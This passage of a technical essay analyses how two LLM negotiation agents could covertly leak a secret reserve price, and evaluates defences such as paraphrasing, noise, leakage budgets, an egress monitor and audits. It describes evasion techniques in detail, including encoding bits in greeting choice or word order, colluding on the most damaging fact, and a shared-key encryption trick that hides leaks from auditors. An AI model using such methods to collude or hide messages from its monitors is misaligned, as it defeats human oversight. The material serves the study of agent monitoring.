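A second model can rewrite the messages so that they sound natural again. If it receives only "refuse" and "6000" along with the public transcript, its wording can't reveal anything else about the reserve. If it instead receives Buyer's full message, it may pass on hidden information along with the meaning. For example, if Buyer mentions the delivery date before the price only when its reserve is high, a faithful rewrite may keep that order. Schroeder de Witt cites an argument that paraphrasing doesn't stop codes based on meaning, but also experiments in which simple paraphrasing made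 messages much less useful.

**Noise.** Random changes reduce a channel's capacity but usually make the system worse for honest users. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which every user must approve an update. A process with secret data can signal to the process requesting the update by approving or vetoing it. If there are 13 other users and each vetoes 10% of updates at random, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.15 bits per update. But even when there is no attack, the random vetoes mean an update needs 4.9 attempts on average.

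According to the guide, adding noise by making a computer's clock imprecise slowed a VAX system by only 5 to 6%, and extra processes that interfere with a channel can reduce its capacity by up to about 75%. If Buyer's 2 bits per turn fell by that much, Seller would need 27 turns instead of seven, which doesn't help much in a long negotiation. Random changes to Buyer's bids would also cost its user money or lose sales.

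**Budgets.** *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a program that combines several of these methods to check everything an agent sends. The program removes invisible characters, standardizes synonyms and grammar, and estimates how many hidden bits each message could contain. It subtracts this estimate from the destination's bit budget, which refills at a fixed rate, and delays or blocks suspicious messages when the budget is empty.

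Metere, who works for the company that makes the monitor, tested it against known ways of hiding data in text, with 20 trials for each. The default settings reduced capacity by an average of 60.2%. This average is misleading because those settings closed some channels completely and left others fully open, so a different choice of tests would change it. The monitor still flagged every attempt. The strictest settings reduced capacity by 100%, but only for the methods tested, and a sender could use a different one.

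The tests also didn't cover the monitor's option to have a language model rewrite each message. If that model is unavailable, the monitor sends the original text, which would be the wrong default for Buyer.

Rounding message times to a grid left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while sending messages on a fixed schedule closed it. Silence can also carry a bit, so the orchestrator should send a standard refusal whenever Buyer says nothing.

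For Buyer's reserve, this account has three weaknesses. It refills, so a patient sender can eventually leak everything. It covers only one destination, so Buyer could send half of the reserve to Seller and half to a shared tool. Its estimate also relies on signs such as long random-looking strings, which a bid of 5073 doesn't contain. The marketplace would do better to give the reserve one account across all destinations, never refill it, and count every choice Buyer makes against it.

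### When one bit does most of the damage

Even a small leakage budget may not be safe if Buyer uses it to send the most damaging information. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem. An ordinary faulty program has no reason to leak one part of a record rather than another, but agents that can reason may realize which fact matters most, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan, and send only that. If both sides already know which fact is worth sending, they don't need the channel to agree on it. Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage need not limit the worst possible harm, and that a single bit may be enough in the extreme case.

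A simple calculation for the marketplace supports part of this argument. Suppose Seller can make only one offer, would accept any price, and considers all reserves equally likely. Buyer accepts any offer at or below its reserve. Seller's income then depends on what it knows:

| What Seller knows | Best offer | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5000 | 2,500 |
| Whether the reserve is even or odd (1 bit) | 5000 | 2,500 |
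| Whether the reserve is at least 5000 (1 bit) | 5000 or 2500 | 3,125 |
| Whether the reserve is at least 6667 (0.92 bits) | 6667 or 3333 | 3,333 |
| The exact reserve (13.3 bits) | The reserve | 5,000 |

One well-chosen yes-or-no answer gives Seller a third of the extra income it could get from knowing the exact reserve, but a badly chosen one gives it no extra income.

Researchers already have a measure that takes this into account. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g*-leakage, which depends on what the adversary can do with the information. The function g(w, x) is the adversary's gain if it takes action w when the secret is x. Without any leak, the best average gain is

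V = max_w Σₓ P(x) g(w, x).

The adversary can choose a different action for each message it observes, which raises its average gain from V to V′. The g-leakage is log₂(V′/V). In the marketplace, the action w is Seller's offer, and the gain is w if Buyer accepts and zero otherwise. The most useful answer in the table raises the average gain from 2,500 to 3,333, so its g-leakage is log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits.

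Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a result they call the Miracle Theorem in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). A channel with k possible messages can multiply the adversary's average gain by at most k, for every secret, every code and every gain function without negative values. One yes-or-no answer can therefore at most double Seller's average income, even if Buyer deliberately picks the most damaging question.

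Schroeder de Witt objects that in g-leakage the analyst chooses the gain function in advance, whereas strategic agents can choose what to leak. The theorem largely resolves this objection because it covers all gain functions. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) goes further with a measure that takes the worst case over everything the adversary might want to guess.

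But the theorem limits a ratio, and the same ratio can mean very different amounts of harm. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a database of 1,000 passwords of 10 bits each, from which a program reveals one at random. The leak raises the chance of guessing the whole database by a factor of 1,024, from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. It raises the chance of guessing at least one user's password by the same factor, from about 0.1% to 100%. If a secret is a yes-or-no fact with equal odds, such as a diagnosis, leaking one bit doubles the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 100%.

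The theorem also excludes negative gains, where one bit can be most dangerous. Suppose an adversary gains $100 by acting on a correct guess and loses $100 by acting on a wrong one. With equal odds, its average gain is zero without information and $100 with one bit, so no ratio can describe the change. Schroeder de Witt worries about a similar case, in which agents use a small signal to choose which harmful action to take together.

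Even then, limiting information does limit harm if the stakes are limited. Let R be the most that the result of any one action can vary with the secret. The analysis of differences by Alvim and colleagues, combined with a standard inequality, implies that the adversary's average gain rises by at most about

R × √(0.35 × I),

where I is the mutual information in bits. In the example, R is $200, and a leak of 0.01 bits is worth at most $12. A leak 100 times as large has a limit only ten times as high, so the harm can fall much more slowly than the number of bits. Small leaks are therefore safest when the stakes are small too. For example, the marketplace could require Seller to commit to a maximum price before Buyer says anything. No leak could then make Buyer pay more than that price.

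These measures describe Seller's gain, which isn't the same as Buyer's loss. In the one-offer example, the leak makes a Buyer with a reserve of 9000 pay 6667 instead of 5000. But a Buyer with a reserve of 4000 gets an offer of 3333 and can make a deal it would otherwise have missed. To measure harm to Buyer, an analyst has to use Buyer's loss as the gain function.

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions and argues that low leakage implies low harm only if at least one of them holds:

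- The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared understanding they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits.

The marketplace can't easily rely on any of these. Buyer normally has no reason to help Seller, but hostile text or faulty training could give it one. Both roles use the same model and know that the reserve matters, so they hardly need to agree on what to send. A single yes-or-no answer can carry 1 bit, which is enough to reveal whether the reserve is at least 6667, since that fact has an entropy of only 0.92 bits.

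The entropy condition is also too weak as stated. The question of whether the reserve is at least 5000 has an entropy of 1 bit. The greeting that reveals 0.53 bits stays below that, but it still lets Seller guess correctly 90% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter condition, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact.

### What an audit can find

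The old criteria relied on audits to deter people from using the channels that remain open, but didn't require anyone to do the audits. An audit has to identify the sender and the receiver, and the guide says it must neither miss any use of a channel nor raise false alarms. This is hard because covert and innocent uses look the same. If a log shows that Buyer wrote 1,700 private tokens, Buyer could have been sending the digit 7 or just planning carefully.

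Statistics can help detect a hidden code if it changes how often certain messages occur. Pandey and colleagues tested monitors on the sender that chose among 16 messages. General monitors that looked at style or unusual wording did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the sender's selection rule could tell a leaking message from an honest one 64.5% of the time when shown one of each. With 16 messages from each sender, it was right 97.2% of the time.

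In some settings, the risk of detection limits how much a sender can hide. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) showed that the number of bits a sender can transmit without detection grows only with the square root of the number of times it uses the channel. A sender that uses the channel 100 times as much can hide only ten times as many bits. This result assumes that no mixture of the sender's signals looks the same as silence.

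This kind of assumption often fails for language. Suppose Buyer normally sends "Hi" or "Hello" at random, with equal probability. If high and low reserves are equally common, it could instead send "Hello" for every high reserve and "Hi" for every low one without changing how often each greeting appears. The greeting would then reveal one bit instead of none, but an auditor who sees only one greeting from each negotiation couldn't tell the difference. Pandey and colleagues proved more generally that even an auditor who knows the exact probability of every message usually can't tell how much the messages reveal.

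The marketplace's own auditor is in a better position, because the orchestrator knows the reserve behind each message. Comparing the two over many negotiations would expose the greeting code. A secret key defeats this test as well. Suppose Buyer and Seller share a random four-digit number, 8214, that the auditor doesn't know. Buyer adds it to its reserve and drops the leading digit:

7350 + 8214 = 15,564, so Buyer sends 5564.

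Seller subtracts 8214 and recovers 7350. To the auditor, 5564 could equally represent a reserve of 4200 with the key 1364, or any other reserve with a suitable key. If Buyer uses a new random key each time, the numbers it sends are statistically independent of its reserves. The guide concludes that audit records generally can't reveal what a channel carried, because the sender can encrypt it first. They also can't show whether random-looking signals contained a message.

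Separate prompts make it harder for Buyer and Seller to share a key in advance. But Schroeder de Witt cites 2026 work on how two agents can agree on a key during a monitored conversation if their messages contain enough randomness. Limiting the number of possible messages works even when an auditor can't read the code. If Buyer can only accept or refuse a single offer, its answer reveals at most one bit, encrypted or not.
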